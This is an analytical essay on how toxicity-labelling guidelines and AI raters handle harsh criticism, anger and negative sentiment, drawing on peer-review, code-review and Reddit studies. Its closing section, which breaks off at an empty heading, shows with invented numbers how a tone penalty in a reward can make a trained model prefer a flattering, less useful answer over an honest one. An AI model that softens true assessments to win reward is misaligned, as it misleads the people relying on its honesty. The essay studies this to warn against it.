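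A judgement can be based on accurate facts and still be unfair. Someone who calls an author incompetent because of one misspelt name may be right about the name, but the verdict is disproportionate. A review that lists every flaw in a good book and none of its strengths can be accurate in each sentence but unfair as a whole, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't detect that unfairness.

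Raters on comment datasets seldom have this information, which is why "without good reason" was so hard to apply in the Unhealthy Comments Corpus. Peer review looks more promising because the paper under review is available and reviewers are supposed to give reasons.

### Toxic sentences in peer reviews

Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, built a test set of sentences from reviews on OpenReview, a website where many computer science conferences publish their reviews. They collected 50,108 reviews from 2018 to 2023 and drew 1,495 at random for annotation. They found no agreed definition of a toxic review, so they assembled one from interviews, earlier studies and advice to reviewers. A sentence is toxic if it belongs to any of four categories:

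| Category | What it covers | An example from the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Emotive comments | sarcasm, rhetorical questions, exclamation marks, and words such as "obviously", "careless" or "just" | "This is not correct!" |
| Lack of constructive feedback | vague criticism without reasons, references or help | "The analysis is shallow." |
| Personal attack | remarks about the authors instead of the work | a suggestion that the authors change careers |
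| Excessive negativity | stress on flaws with no mention of merits | "This paper has no significance." |

Only the personal attack category requires a remark about a person. The other categories cover a great deal of criticism of a work. One example of excessive negativity is a reviewer's statement that no revision could make the paper suitable for the journal, but the editor may have asked the reviewer to decide exactly that.

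Unsupported criticism is a fault in a review, because the authors can't learn from it, but it isn't necessarily toxic. "The analysis is shallow" may be lazy, but it is not hostile or rude. Unsupported criticism is also hard to identify from a single sentence. Luo and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who calls a paper badly written should add that examples will follow. A reviewer who gives ten examples in the next paragraph without announcing them is just as helpful, but a rater who sees only the opening sentence may still judge it unsupported.

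Five computer science students picked out sentences for senior researchers to judge. Three researchers labelled the first 50, and the two who agreed most closely labelled another 300. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and could change their ratings. Much of the discussion was about whether a word was emotive or merely assertive, and the researchers settled on testing whether deleting the word would weaken the criticism. In one disputed sentence, deleting "just" left the criticism intact, so the word counted as emotive. In another, a reviewer complained that a paper lacked "any" clear discussion of its relevance. Deleting "any" would have weakened the criticism, so the word counted as assertive.

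The final set has 313 sentences, 131 toxic and 182 not. Lack of constructive feedback was the most common category, and only five sentences contained a personal attack. A toxic label here therefore usually means that a reviewer was vague or relentlessly negative about a paper rather than insulting to its authors.

Luo and colleagues left 37 sentences out of their test set because the researchers didn't agree on them. One was "While the selected baseline is important, it is not sufficient." One researcher saw no problem, while the other found the sentence unconstructive because it didn't explain what was missing. A definition of fair criticism is most needed for sentences like this, so leaving them out makes the test set easier than real reviewing.

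### A sentiment classifier as a toxicity detector

Toxic reviews are negative, so Luo and colleagues tried using a sentiment classifier to detect toxicity. The classifier gives each sentence positive, neutral and negative scores. Under one rule, a sentence counted as toxic if its negative score was higher than its positive score. Under a stricter rule, the negative score had to be the highest of the three.

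They compared the results with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters and corrects for chance:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is the share of sentences on which the two agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels a sentence toxic. As with alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Under the stricter rule, the classifier matched the researchers on 174 of 313 sentences, so *P*ₒ = 0.556. It labelled 170 sentences toxic (54%) and the researchers labelled 131 toxic (42%), so *P*ₑ = 0.54 × 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.58 ≈ 0.49 and kappa is about 0.12. A program that labelled every sentence harmless would have matched the researchers on more sentences (182), but its kappa would be 0.

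The table adds the results for two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The error counts follow from the published accuracy and precision.

| Method | Harmless sentences called toxic (of 182) | Toxic sentences missed (of 131) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: more negative than positive | 145 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment: negative score highest | 89 | 50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 177 | 0 | 0.02 |
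| GPT-4, simple prompt | 165 | 3 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, summary of the definition | 94 | 13 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed instructions | 93 | 24 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | 38 | 30 | 0.56 |

The sentiment classifier may have been right about sentiment. It scored about half of the harmless sentences as mainly negative, as one would expect from people whose job is to find faults. Luo and colleagues note that the stricter rule still did better than most of the open language models they tried, and conclude that negative sentiment matches toxicity "to some degree". But the kappa was only 0.12, which is very low agreement, even under a definition that counts excessive negativity as toxic.

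When the prompt asked only whether a sentence from a peer review was toxic, GPT-4 labeled 293 of the 313 sentences toxic. A prompt that explained the four categories in detail reduced its false alarms from 165 to 38, but GPT-4 also missed more toxic sentences. Part of the improvement came from giving the model these researchers' own definition of toxicity, which includes vague criticism. Kappa rose to 0.63 for the answers in which GPT-4 reported more than 95% confidence. It was perfect at 100% confidence, but that covers only three sentences. Both models tested are several generations old, so the scores don't describe current systems.

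Perspective API had the opposite problem. Its toxicity scores averaged 0.03 and never exceeded 0.32, so it would have flagged nothing at any common cut-off. Even the best cut-off, chosen afterwards and far below what anyone would use in practice, gave a kappa of only about 0.25. The tool was trained on news comments and Wikipedia discussions and relied mostly on swearing and name-calling to detect toxicity, which are rare in reviews.

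### One review sentence in three versions

Suppose a paper claims that a program recognises tumours with 99% accuracy, and a reviewer rejects the claim. The reviewer could write:

- **Severe and specific:** "The accuracy claim is wrong, because a third of the test images also appear in the training data."
- **Severe and unsupported:** "The accuracy claim is worthless."
- **Personal:** "The authors are too careless to be trusted with an experiment."

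Under the peer-review definition, the unsupported version is toxic because it gives no reason, and the personal version is toxic because it attacks the authors. The specific version should pass, but a strict rater could still call it toxic. Luo and colleagues agreed to count criticism as unconstructive if it lacks either "helpful suggestions" or reasons, and the specific version gives a decisive reason but no suggestion. The reviewer could fix this by adding that the authors should collect new test images.

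None of the labels depends on whether the reviewer is right. If the images don't overlap, the specific version is false and damaging, even though it is a model of how to phrase criticism. If they do overlap, "worthless" may be an accurate summary. Even the personal version has some basis if the authors made the same mistake in their last four papers, though it would still be a poor thing to write in a review. Specific reasons make criticism possible to check but don't make it true, and a rater who hasn't opened the paper can only see that a reason is given.

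### Rejecting code and insulting it

Programmers have a practical advantage over most critics, since they can often settle a dispute by running the code. Their guidelines nevertheless concentrate on wording. The most detailed is the rule book by Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*. Two of them read 1,000 texts, starting from Conversation AI's guidelines, and agreed on nine rules:

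1. A swear word makes a sentence toxic.
2. So does an acronym for one, such as "wtf".
3. So does an insult to a person or a "person's work".
4. So does an attack on someone's identity.
5. So does a threat.
6. So does a reference to sexual activity.
7. So does flirtation.
8. A demeaning word such as "stupid" is not toxic when writers apply it to themselves or their own work, unless one of the earlier rules applies.
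9. Everything else is non-toxic.

Blunt rejection of code falls under the last rule. Its example is a reviewer who tells a colleague to delete code because another file already does the job. "This is wrong, remove it" would also pass. But the rule about insults covers work as well as people, and Sarker and colleagues explain that calling another developer's code "garbage" would be toxic. The same word is harmless when it means leftover data in a computer's memory. The rules don't define where criticism of code becomes an insult, which leaves it unclear how to label words between "wrong" and "garbage", such as "clumsy", "pointless" and "a mess".

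*Combating Toxic Language* says these rules help raters distinguish technical disagreement from real toxicity. They probably do, but none of them mentions disagreement. Technical criticism counts as non-toxic only if it breaks none of the rules, and one swear word is enough to make it toxic. In the example for the first rule, a programmer swears about the state of the 32-bit version of some software and doesn't want the 64-bit version to end up the same way. The sentence counts as toxic even though it doesn't attack a colleague.

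Two of the researchers labelled 6,533 code review comments using the rules and agreed on 91% of them (kappa 0.73). After discussion, they classed 20% as toxic. This share is high because they included every comment with a high Perspective score; they estimated that less than 1% of a random sample would be toxic. By their labels, about three in five of the comments that Perspective flagged in 2020 were harmless. Many contained technical words such as "kill" (stop a program) or "dead" (code that never runs).

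A later project shows how broadly a rule about words can apply. In *ToxiSpanSE*, Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) asked two raters to mark the toxic words in 3,757 code review comments already labelled toxic. In one comment, the raters marked both "screwed up" and "ugly", though the writer was only suggesting that the formatting had gone wrong or that the reviewing software had displayed it badly. In another, the writer admits that something "sucked" and says they fixed it. A sentence saying that some code "is a crap" at least judges a colleague's work, but the remark about formatting hardly criticises anyone. The raters agreed closely on which words to mark (alpha 0.81), but this doesn't show that the comments deserved the toxic label in the first place.

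### Pushback and destructive criticism

Google researchers Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) studied the problem from the code author's side. They surveyed 1,317 of the company's developers about bad experiences with code review, which they called "pushback", and compared the answers with review records. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) defines pushback as the perception of "unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change.

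A blocked change is therefore part of the definition but isn't enough to count as pushback. A reviewer can refuse the same change five times without causing pushback if the author accepts the refusals as a normal part of the job. The definition can also capture behaviour that a rule about wording would miss, such as a string of polite but pointless objections. As in definitions of incivility, the weak spot is the word "unnecessary", which here is judged by the person whose code has just been refused. Egelman and colleagues acknowledged this and said they aimed to measure feelings, not explain them.

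Developers rarely felt pushback, but it had bad consequences when they did. Signals from the review records identified most cases but also raised many false alarms, so the researchers suggested using them only to prompt people to reconsider how a review was going. *Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review* notes that these signals came from information about the review, not from its text. A long, contentious review can look much the same in the records whether the cause is a bullying reviewer or dangerous code.

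Murphy-Hill also reports that some demographic groups experience more pushback than others. If their code is equally good, part of the harshness they face is undeserved. Each comment may look like a reasonable objection, so the unfairness becomes visible only when someone compares many reviews.

ToxiSpanSE summarises "destructive criticism" as negative feedback that is nonspecific and has a harsh or sarcastic tone, so the term covers both content and manner. *Don't Give Destructive Criticism in Code Review* (Blincoe, 2022) gives two examples from a survey. Both reviewers want to remove a null check, which tests for a missing value. One begins "What the heck is this?" and says that the check isn't needed. The other explains that the operation, "instanceOf", needs no protection against missing values. The second comment is both calmer and more informative, so the examples don't separate the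 effect of tone from the effect of explanation.

The survey behind the talk, reported in *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues, 2022), had 93 participants. According to a summary by the Human Aspects of Software Engineering Lab, women and non-binary participants reported being less motivated than men to continue working after destructive criticism. The summary also mentions conflicting opinions about such criticism, so even people in the same trade disagree about how harsh criticism can acceptably be.

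*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes toxic comments as aggressive, insulting or "profoundly negative" language that attacks the author instead of "constructively critiquing the code". Because a comment must attack the author to count as toxic, the definition leaves room for severe criticism of the code. But the paper then proposes a software agent to monitor and regulate the "sentiment" of review comments. If the agent really measured sentiment, it would react to every serious bug report, even one that didn't attack the author.

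| Scheme | May a reviewer bluntly reject code? | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule book of 2020 | yes | a swear word, or an insult to the code or its author |
| Pushback | yes, if the author sees no needless conflict | the author's perception |
| Destructive criticism | yes, if the criticism is specific or calm | vagueness together with a harsh or sarcastic tone |
| *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* | yes, if it concerns the code | an attack on the author |

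### Protecting criticism and absorbing it

Outside these professions, few definitions mention fair criticism. Ren and colleagues do, and their exception for severe but rational criticism depends on distinguishing "offensive" from "toxic". "Offensive" describes a reaction of disgust or discomfort, while "toxic" follows Jigsaw's definition. A devastating review may upset an author, and the rater can acknowledge this without calling the reviewer's comment harmful.

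The distinction depends on what "rational" means. If it means calm, then calm slander counts as rational and an angry but accurate complaint doesn't. If it means well founded, raters again need to know the facts. Ren and colleagues' survey of Chinese platforms shows problems with both readings. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, they find people belittling others "under the cloak of rationality", so a comment can sound reasonable and still be toxic. On Dianping, a site for restaurant and shop reviews, they count exaggerated and invented complaints as toxic, including false claims about food safety. A review saying "The kitchen had rats" could therefore be a useful warning or a toxic attack on the business, depending on whether it is true. They concede that true and fake reviews are hard to tell apart. Elsewhere, though, they give rumours as an example of content that can be harmful without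 being toxic, so it is unclear how much a comment's truth matters to whether it is toxic.

By contrast, one scheme for labelling Reddit comments counts some criticism as a personal attack. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) set out to estimate what share of personal attacks Reddit's moderators remove. A comment counted as a personal attack if it met any one of a list of criteria, which included vulgar insults and accusations of stupidity, but also accusations of ignorance and of argumentative fallacies. Read literally, these criteria make "That's a straw man, I never said taxes should be zero" a personal attack, even though it criticises what somebody did in an argument, gives the reason and is easy to check by scrolling up.

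The criteria come from *Before Name-calling* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018), which used them for a different purpose. The researchers studied a Reddit debate forum where moderators delete rude or hostile comments. They had seven people mark the words that made each of 400 arguments an attack on the opponent, then sorted the marked passages into types. Vulgar insults made up 31.3%, accusations of ignorance 3.5%, accusations of lying 2.6% and accusations of fallacies 1.7%. Another 2.6% called something the opponent had written idiotic, which is criticism of a work, though crude.

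These figures describe what attacks contain, so they don't show that every comment with one of these features is an attack. In one published example, the writer complains that an opponent "still" refuses to admit to using a straw man, but something else in the same comment may well have made it hostile. Habernal and colleagues noted that their typology needed testing, but Wei and colleagues turned it into a checklist on which a single item was enough.

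Their annotators did use some judgement. They labelled a rude comment as an attack only if it didn't engage with the comment above it. They also opened the original thread when that helped, and treated a comment as an attack if it was part of a flame war. But they worked at about 600 comments an hour, or six seconds each. In a check on 100 comments, two annotators agreed on 96, but attacks were so rare that kappa was only 0.69.

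The choice of criteria can affect how a regulator judges moderators. Wei and colleagues estimated that moderators of Reddit's main politics forum removed at most about 10% of personal attacks, compared with 84% in a legal advice forum. If some of the remaining "attacks" in the politics forum are users pointing out bad arguments, the moderators were right to leave them, and the low figure partly reflects their tolerance of debate.

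### Manner or merit

A guideline can ask raters to judge only the manner of a criticism, or it can ask whether the harshness is justified. Judging manner has the great advantage that all the evidence is in the text. Critics also seem to lose little by it. Blincoe disputes the idea that a code reviewer must choose between being honest and being nice. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), an engineer observes that people who hear something negative usually defend themselves "instead of listening". If so, scorn defeats the critic's purpose. Luo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 35 toxic sentences from peer reviews more politely, and human judges preferred 28 of the new versions.

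In one failed rewrite, GPT-3.5 kept a reviewer's description of a paper's novelty as "incremental", a standard way of saying that it adds little, but presented it as "a positive aspect of the study". The sentence became friendlier because it no longer made the criticism. Some verdicts are unpleasant in any wording, and a rater who keeps looking for a nicer one will end up objecting to the verdict itself. The examples of excessive negativity in the peer-review guideline already have this problem. One of them, "This paper has no significance", contains no rude word, so it can only have been included for its severity.

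Readers also perceive hostility that nobody intended. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a respondent says that review comments can be "rather dry" and seem negative, although reviewers usually don't mean them that way. The engineer who spoke of people defending themselves was also talking about anything negative, not just rudeness. If raters judge a comment's manner by how it might feel to the recipient, they may again label plain criticism as toxic.

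Asking annotators whether criticism is deserved comes closer to the ordinary idea of fairness. Whether it is fair to call an author "careless" depends on whether the author was careless. Under a guideline that ignores this, a whistleblower's accusation and a slanderer's get the same label. Several incivility schemes have this problem because they count every accusation of lying as uncivil, even when it is true.

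But people who insult others generally believe the insult is deserved, so an exemption for deserved harshness would allow a good deal of abuse. Raters would also have to decide who is right about the minister, and Muddiman's experiments with party supporters suggest they would tend to favour their own side. Their labels would then be judgements on a political dispute, made in seconds without access to the evidence.

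Whether raters should ask if harsh criticism is justified can reasonably depend on the setting. A journal editor has the paper and can check whether the test images overlap with the training data, and a senior programmer can run the code, so both should check whether a harsh review is justified before rebuking the reviewer. Luo and colleagues' raters, however, judged isolated sentences, and the researchers themselves remark that nobody can make a criticism more constructive without reading the paper. Raters of public comments have even less information, so they are better off judging manner, as long as the guideline explicitly states that severity is not part of manner.

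The deletion test from the peer-review study is a good start. A rater using it checks whether any scorn could be removed without weakening the criticism. "The minister lied to parliament twice and is unfit for office" contains no such scorn, because removing "lied" would remove the accusation and removing "unfit for office" would remove the conclusion. A rater can also see that the comment names acts that others can check. If the minister turned out to have told the truth both times, a moderator would have good reason to remove the comment because it is false, not because it is toxic.

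## Whether more exact wording changes the labels

An instruction such as "severe criticism is not toxic" protects critics only if the people or programs assigning the labels follow it. Researchers have tested different instructions on the same texts, but have mostly measured agreement among raters or with earlier labels. Few have looked separately at how the instructions affect the labels given to texts that express anger, sadness or criticism.

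### Surveying opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of guideline. Under a descriptive guideline, raters use their own judgement, so the labels work like survey responses. Under a prescriptive guideline, every rater is expected to apply the same stated view, whether or not they share it. A researcher who wants to know whom swearing offends needs descriptive labels, while a company training a classifier to enforce its house rules needs prescriptive ones.

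Exclusions belong in prescriptive guidelines. If a form is meant to collect raters' personal reactions, telling them that anger doesn't count distorts the results, because some of them do find anger toxic.

When raters disagree under a prescriptive guideline, either someone misapplied the instructions or the instructions have a gap, and the researchers can fix either problem. Under a descriptive guideline, the raters may simply hold different beliefs, and without a correct answer it is hard to tell whether a label reflects a rater's belief or a mistake.

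Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets that don't choose between recording the range of raters' opinions and applying one rule consistently, because their labels do neither. Jigsaw's rating form arguably has this problem. It looks prescriptive because it defines each level, but raters must use their own judgement to decide what is "unreasonable" and who might leave the discussion.

A prescriptive guideline gives the people who write it a lot of power, since they choose the view that everyone else applies and may overlook minorities. But the view is in writing, so people can dispute it. No guideline can cover every comment, and raters use their own judgement where there are gaps.

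### A short definition and a full guideline

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
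| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Many toxicity datasets also use definitions of only a sentence or two, which may do as little to improve agreement. The detailed guidelines raised agreement greatly.

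The published figures also give a rough idea of how often raters used each label. With two labels, chance agreement is *P*ₑ = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of the less common label. If kappa was calculated from the average agreement, *p* was about 17% in the prescriptive group and 20% in the other two. Assuming that "hateful" was the less common label in all three groups, the detailed guidelines barely changed how often raters chose it, and mainly made them choose it for the same tweets as each other.

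The experiment can't show which part of the detailed guidelines worked. They were longer and more explicit than the short definition, and any exclusions they contained were only one of the differences. The result also concerns hate speech, so it may not apply to complaints and bad reviews. Fuller definitions did not reliably improve annotator agreement for the Unhealthy Comments Corpus.

### Aggression and its direction

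A more recent guideline comes closer to the problem of negative sentiment. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, wanted to stop raters from labelling casual swearing and African American English as offensive. Under her criteria, a text is toxic only if it is aggressive and explicitly directed at other people:

toxic ⇔ (*D* = 1) and (*A* ≥ 1).

The direction *D* is 1 if the text addresses or refers to a particular person or group in a way that signals "an interpersonal attack or criticism", and 0 otherwise. The aggression level *A* is 0, 1 or 2, based on a points system. Slurs, swear words and words such as "stupid" or "hate" score one point. Features that strengthen aggression without being aggressive themselves score half a point. These include "must", "should", the adverb "fucking", commands, rhetorical questions and irony. A score of 1 means mild aggression, and anything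 higher means intense aggression.

Under the criteria, most of the test comments that express negative sentiment are not labelled toxic. The sad comment is about the speaker, so *D* is 0. The angry patient is mainly describing a feeling, and "fucking" scores only half a point. The judgement on the minister is directed at a person, but none of its words clearly scores a point. But the levels don't cover a score of half a point, so it is unclear how a rater should classify "The minister must resign".

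Criticism of a work is less safe from being labeled toxic. "Your argument is stupid" addresses someone and contains an aggressive word, so it counts as toxic even though it condemns only the argument. Including "criticism" in the definition of direction makes this result harder to avoid, because only the list of aggressive words then distinguishes criticism from attack.

Hou tested the criteria on 400 tweets, also from the Davidson dataset. Two graduate students labelled them without criteria, answering only whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. They agreed on 76.5% (Cohen's kappa 0.52). Two others, trained to use the criteria, agreed on 92.5% (kappa 0.75). With only two raters per condition, one unusual rater could change either result a lot. The pairs also differed in more than their use of the criteria. Hou deliberately paired a marketing student with a linguistics student for the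 test without criteria, while both raters who used the criteria were linguistics students. Their shared background might have raised their agreement under any guideline.

The labels did differ between the two pairs. A rater with criteria and a rater without them agreed on only 66% to 76% of the tweets, depending on which two were compared. All four raters also agreed with the tweets' original labels slightly less often than expected by chance.

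Raters can agree on labels that are wrong. If a guideline defined every comment containing the word "you" as toxic, raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would label "Thank you" toxic and "People from that country are vermin" non-toxic. Kappa measures only agreement, so to find out whether an exclusion protects criticism, researchers would have to choose examples of fair criticism in advance and count how many of those examples raters label toxic.

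### Jigsaw's definition in a prompt

When a language model does the rating, researchers can easily change one sentence of the instructions and rerun the whole task. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) gave three models 3,480 social media comments that crowdworkers had labelled toxic or not toxic. Half of the 16 prompts contained Jigsaw's definition, and six of those eight also told the model to call a text toxic only if it met the definition. The prompts also varied in length, whether they asked for a label or a score, and whether they asked for an explanation.

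| Model | Accuracy without the definition | Accuracy with the definition |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 69.5% | 73.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.7% | 81.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 31.4% | 24.2% |

The definition made ChatGPT more accurate and the other two models less accurate. Asking ChatGPT for a label instead of a score raised its accuracy more than the definition did, from 68.6% to 74.0%. If the definition determined the answers, the format shouldn't matter so much.

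Accuracy is a poor guide here because the crowdworkers had labelled 2,885 of the comments not toxic. A program that always answered "not toxic" would have been right 83% of the time, more often than any model in the table. Atreja and colleagues don't report whether the definition changed how the models labelled harsh but harmless comments. The models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they still give a reason not to judge a definition by a single prompt.

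### The word "you"

In the much newer *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance gave seven language models the four-level question from Civil Comments and compared their answers with the crowd's labels. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five smaller open models. Haiku and Qwen, one of the open models, labelled 1.25 million news comments, and the others labelled a sample of 60,668.

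Both Claude models received the same definitions as the human raters but applied them much more strictly. Haiku flagged 65% of the comments the crowd considered toxic and 19% of those it considered harmless. A single human rater, compared with the majority of the others, flagged 60% of the comments they considered toxic and 6.5% of those they considered harmless. Haiku's kappa with the crowd was 0.25, while the single rater's was 0.43.

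Haiku was especially likely to flag comments that address somebody, so the researchers tested whether the pronoun itself mattered by replacing "you" with "they" throughout the sample. Haiku's flags on harmless comments fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, and Sonnet's fell from 23.2% to 19.2%. Among harmless comments with exactly three second-person words, the share that Haiku flagged fell by 13 percentage points. Replacing "they" with "you" in other comments raised the share it flagged by about five points. The open models were also more likely to flag comments that address somebody. When the researchers set each of the seven models to flag about as many comments as the crowd did, all of them flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

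This matters for criticism because people often address it to the person they disagree with. However, the experiment changed the pronoun and left the criticism in place, so it doesn't measure how the models treat criticism itself. In one set of clearly harmless replies, Haiku flagged 28.4% as written and 19.5% after the pronoun change. Anger, sarcasm or plain disagreement may explain some of the remaining flags, but the paper doesn't separate their effects.

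The crowd is also sometimes wrong. No rater labelled "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though most people would recognise it as an insult. Haiku labelled it toxic, but switched to "not toxic" when "you" was changed to "they". The first label was probably right and the second wrong, since the remark is just as contemptuous in the third person.

### Telling the model what not to count

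The researchers then tried an exclusion, telling Haiku that addressing someone directly is "not by itself toxic" and that it should judge what the comment says to or about that person. The table compares this with other changes to the prompt, all tested on the sample.

| Prompt | Comments flagged | Kappa with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| With the exclusion | 20.4% | 0.25 |
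| Definitions reworded without "you" | 22.6% | 0.24 |
| With 8 labelled examples | 22.8% | 0.27 |
| With 16 labelled examples | 26.3% | 0.24 |
| With extended thinking | 24.0% | 0.23 |

The crowd labeled 7.5% of these comments toxic, so the exclusion closed only about an eighth of the gap. A similar note worked slightly better with Sonnet, reducing the share it flagged from 27.1% to 24.2%.

With the exclusion, Haiku flagged fewer comments overall, but the error that the exclusion was supposed to correct distorted the trend in toxicity by thread depth even more. Toxicity falls slightly as a thread gets deeper according to the crowd's labels, but rises according to Haiku's, mainly because deeper replies contain more second-person words. The difference between the two trends was 1.24 percentage points per reply level with the original prompt and 1.50 with the exclusion.

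Showing Haiku the previous comment didn't help either. In a subset of 9,903 replies, the original human raters, who didn't see the previous comment, called 7.2% toxic. Human raters who saw it called 1.2% toxic, while Haiku flagged 30.4% when given it.

### Questions that exclude criticism

Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on other forums, using both the toxicity question and a question written for each dataset. The question about abuse on Reddit excludes disagreement, criticism of ideas, objections to abuse and swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. The question about personal attacks on Wikipedia excludes disagreement, criticism of edits or arguments, and "firm but civil language". These exclusions are among the clearest in any instructions for human or AI raters.

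The table shows how much more often Haiku flagged comments containing "you" than comments without it, in percentage points. It covers only comments that human raters had found free of the harm named in the first column.

| Forum and type of harm | Toxicity question | Dataset's own question | Does its own question exclude criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, abuse | 11.3 | 5.4 | yes |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 16.5 | 7.8 | yes |
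| Reddit, hate speech | 23.7 | 2.9 | no |
| Gab, hate speech | 28.4 | 5.9 | no |

The exclusions may not explain why the gap halved, because it shrank even more under the hate speech questions, which don't mention criticism. Asking about a narrower kind of harm can evidently reduce these flags without any exclusion. The new questions also replaced four levels with "yes" or "no", which may also have affected the gap. To measure the effect of the exclusions alone, researchers would need to ask the same question with and without them.

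Not all of the drop comes from correcting errors, either. A comment can be free of hate speech and still be toxic, so Haiku may have correctly flagged it under the toxicity question. The gaps that remain under each dataset's own question are stronger evidence of error. Even when the instructions explicitly protected criticism, Haiku was more likely to flag harmless comments that addressed someone than ones that didn't.

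Longer instructions had larger effects in the studies of peer reviews and mental health stigma. They cut false alarms by more than half but also made the models miss more real cases. Models can therefore follow a detailed definition to some extent, but it may also make them flag less overall, including less real harm.

### An extra level on Jigsaw's scale

Another approach is to change the answer options instead of the definition. For example, Jigsaw's four-level form could have a fifth level, "negative but civil", for comments that express anger, sadness, criticism or a severe judgement without insulting, threatening or demeaning anyone. The table applies this invented level to the six test comments to illustrate how wording might affect labels. The level has not been tested as a remedy.

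| Comment | Level on Jigsaw's form | Level on the extended form |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | uncertain | negative but civil, if swearing at nobody counts as civil |
| Sadness | not toxic | negative but civil |
| Criticism | probably not toxic | negative but civil |
| Harsh but fair judgement | uncertain | probably negative but civil |
| Insult | toxic | toxic |
| Polite exclusion | toxic | toxic, or wrongly negative but civil |

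The more exact wording makes the most difference for the judgement on the minister. A rater who finds it too harsh for "neutral, civil, or even nice" no longer has to call it toxic or claim to be unsure. The labels for the sad comment and the criticism also change, but mainly from one harmless level to another. These labels would give a classifier examples of comments that raters recognised as negative but did not consider toxic.

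The angry comment shows how a level's name can discourage raters from following its description. The patient insults nobody, so the comment fits the description, but many raters would hesitate to call "fucking furious" civil. "Negative but not an attack" would be a better name. It would also fit the polite exclusion less well than "civil" does. That comment courteously proposes taking away a group's vote, so its tone is plainly civil, and the original name could lead a rater in a hurry to move it from "toxic" to a harmless level.

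Annotators may also use a new middle level for real but mild insults. An annotator who dislikes conflict might choose it for "You're not very bright, are you?" only because it feels less severe than "toxic".

The effect on the final label depends on who changes their vote. Suppose two of four raters call the judgement on the minister toxic, one is unsure and one chooses "not toxic". The toxic fraction is 0.5, which was enough for a toxic label in Jigsaw's competition. If one of the two who chose "toxic" switches to the new level, the fraction falls to 0.25 and the comment is no longer labelled toxic. If only the other two switch, the fraction stays at 0.5 and the label doesn't change.

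Averaging creates another problem, because researchers have to assign a number to the new "negative but civil" level. If one rater calls a sad comment very toxic (−2) and three call it not toxic (1 each), the average is (−2 + 3)/4 = 0.25, so the comment counts as not toxic. If those three switch to "negative but civil" and researchers score that level as 1, nothing changes. But if they score it as 0 because it sits in the middle of the scale, the average falls to −0.5 and the comment counts as toxic, even though three of its four raters chose a level meant to keep such comments from being labeled toxic.

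## What language models learn when toxicity labels absorb negative sentiment

When raters label a sad or angry comment toxic, the error can affect language models too. Developers train a classifier on the labels and can then use its scores to remove high-scoring text from a model's training data, discard high-scoring replies before users see them, or choose between rewrites of a sentence.

The score can also become part of the reward, a number that rates each answer during training. Training adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. Most of the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between two answers.

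### How a penalty on tone changes the best answer

Suppose a writer asks a language model whether a novel is ready for publishers, and it isn't. All the numbers in this example are invented. The reward for an answer is

*R* = *q* − *λs*,

where *q* is the answer's quality, *s* is its toxicity score and *λ* is the weight that developers give to toxicity. Suppose also that the score mixes harm *h* with negative tone *n*:

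*s* = 0.7*h* + 0.3*n*.

| Answer | *q* | *h* | *n* | *s* | *R* if *λ* = 0.5 | *R* if *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot collapses halfway. Don't send it yet." | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.665 | 0.53 |
| "A promising draft that needs a little polish." | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| "You can't write, and the plot collapses halfway." | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.215 | −0.27 |

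The honest answer gets the highest reward under the lighter penalty, but the heavier penalty puts the softened answer first, even though it is less useful and the honest answer harms nobody. These two answers change order at *λ* = 0.2/0.24 ≈ 0.83. If the score measured only harm, the honest answer would get the highest reward at any weight, and the insult would still get the lowest at both weights in the table.

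The form of the penalty also matters. The honest answer would not be penalised if developers penalised only answers that score above 0.5, but it would be if they lowered the cut-off to 0.2.

### Filtering the training text

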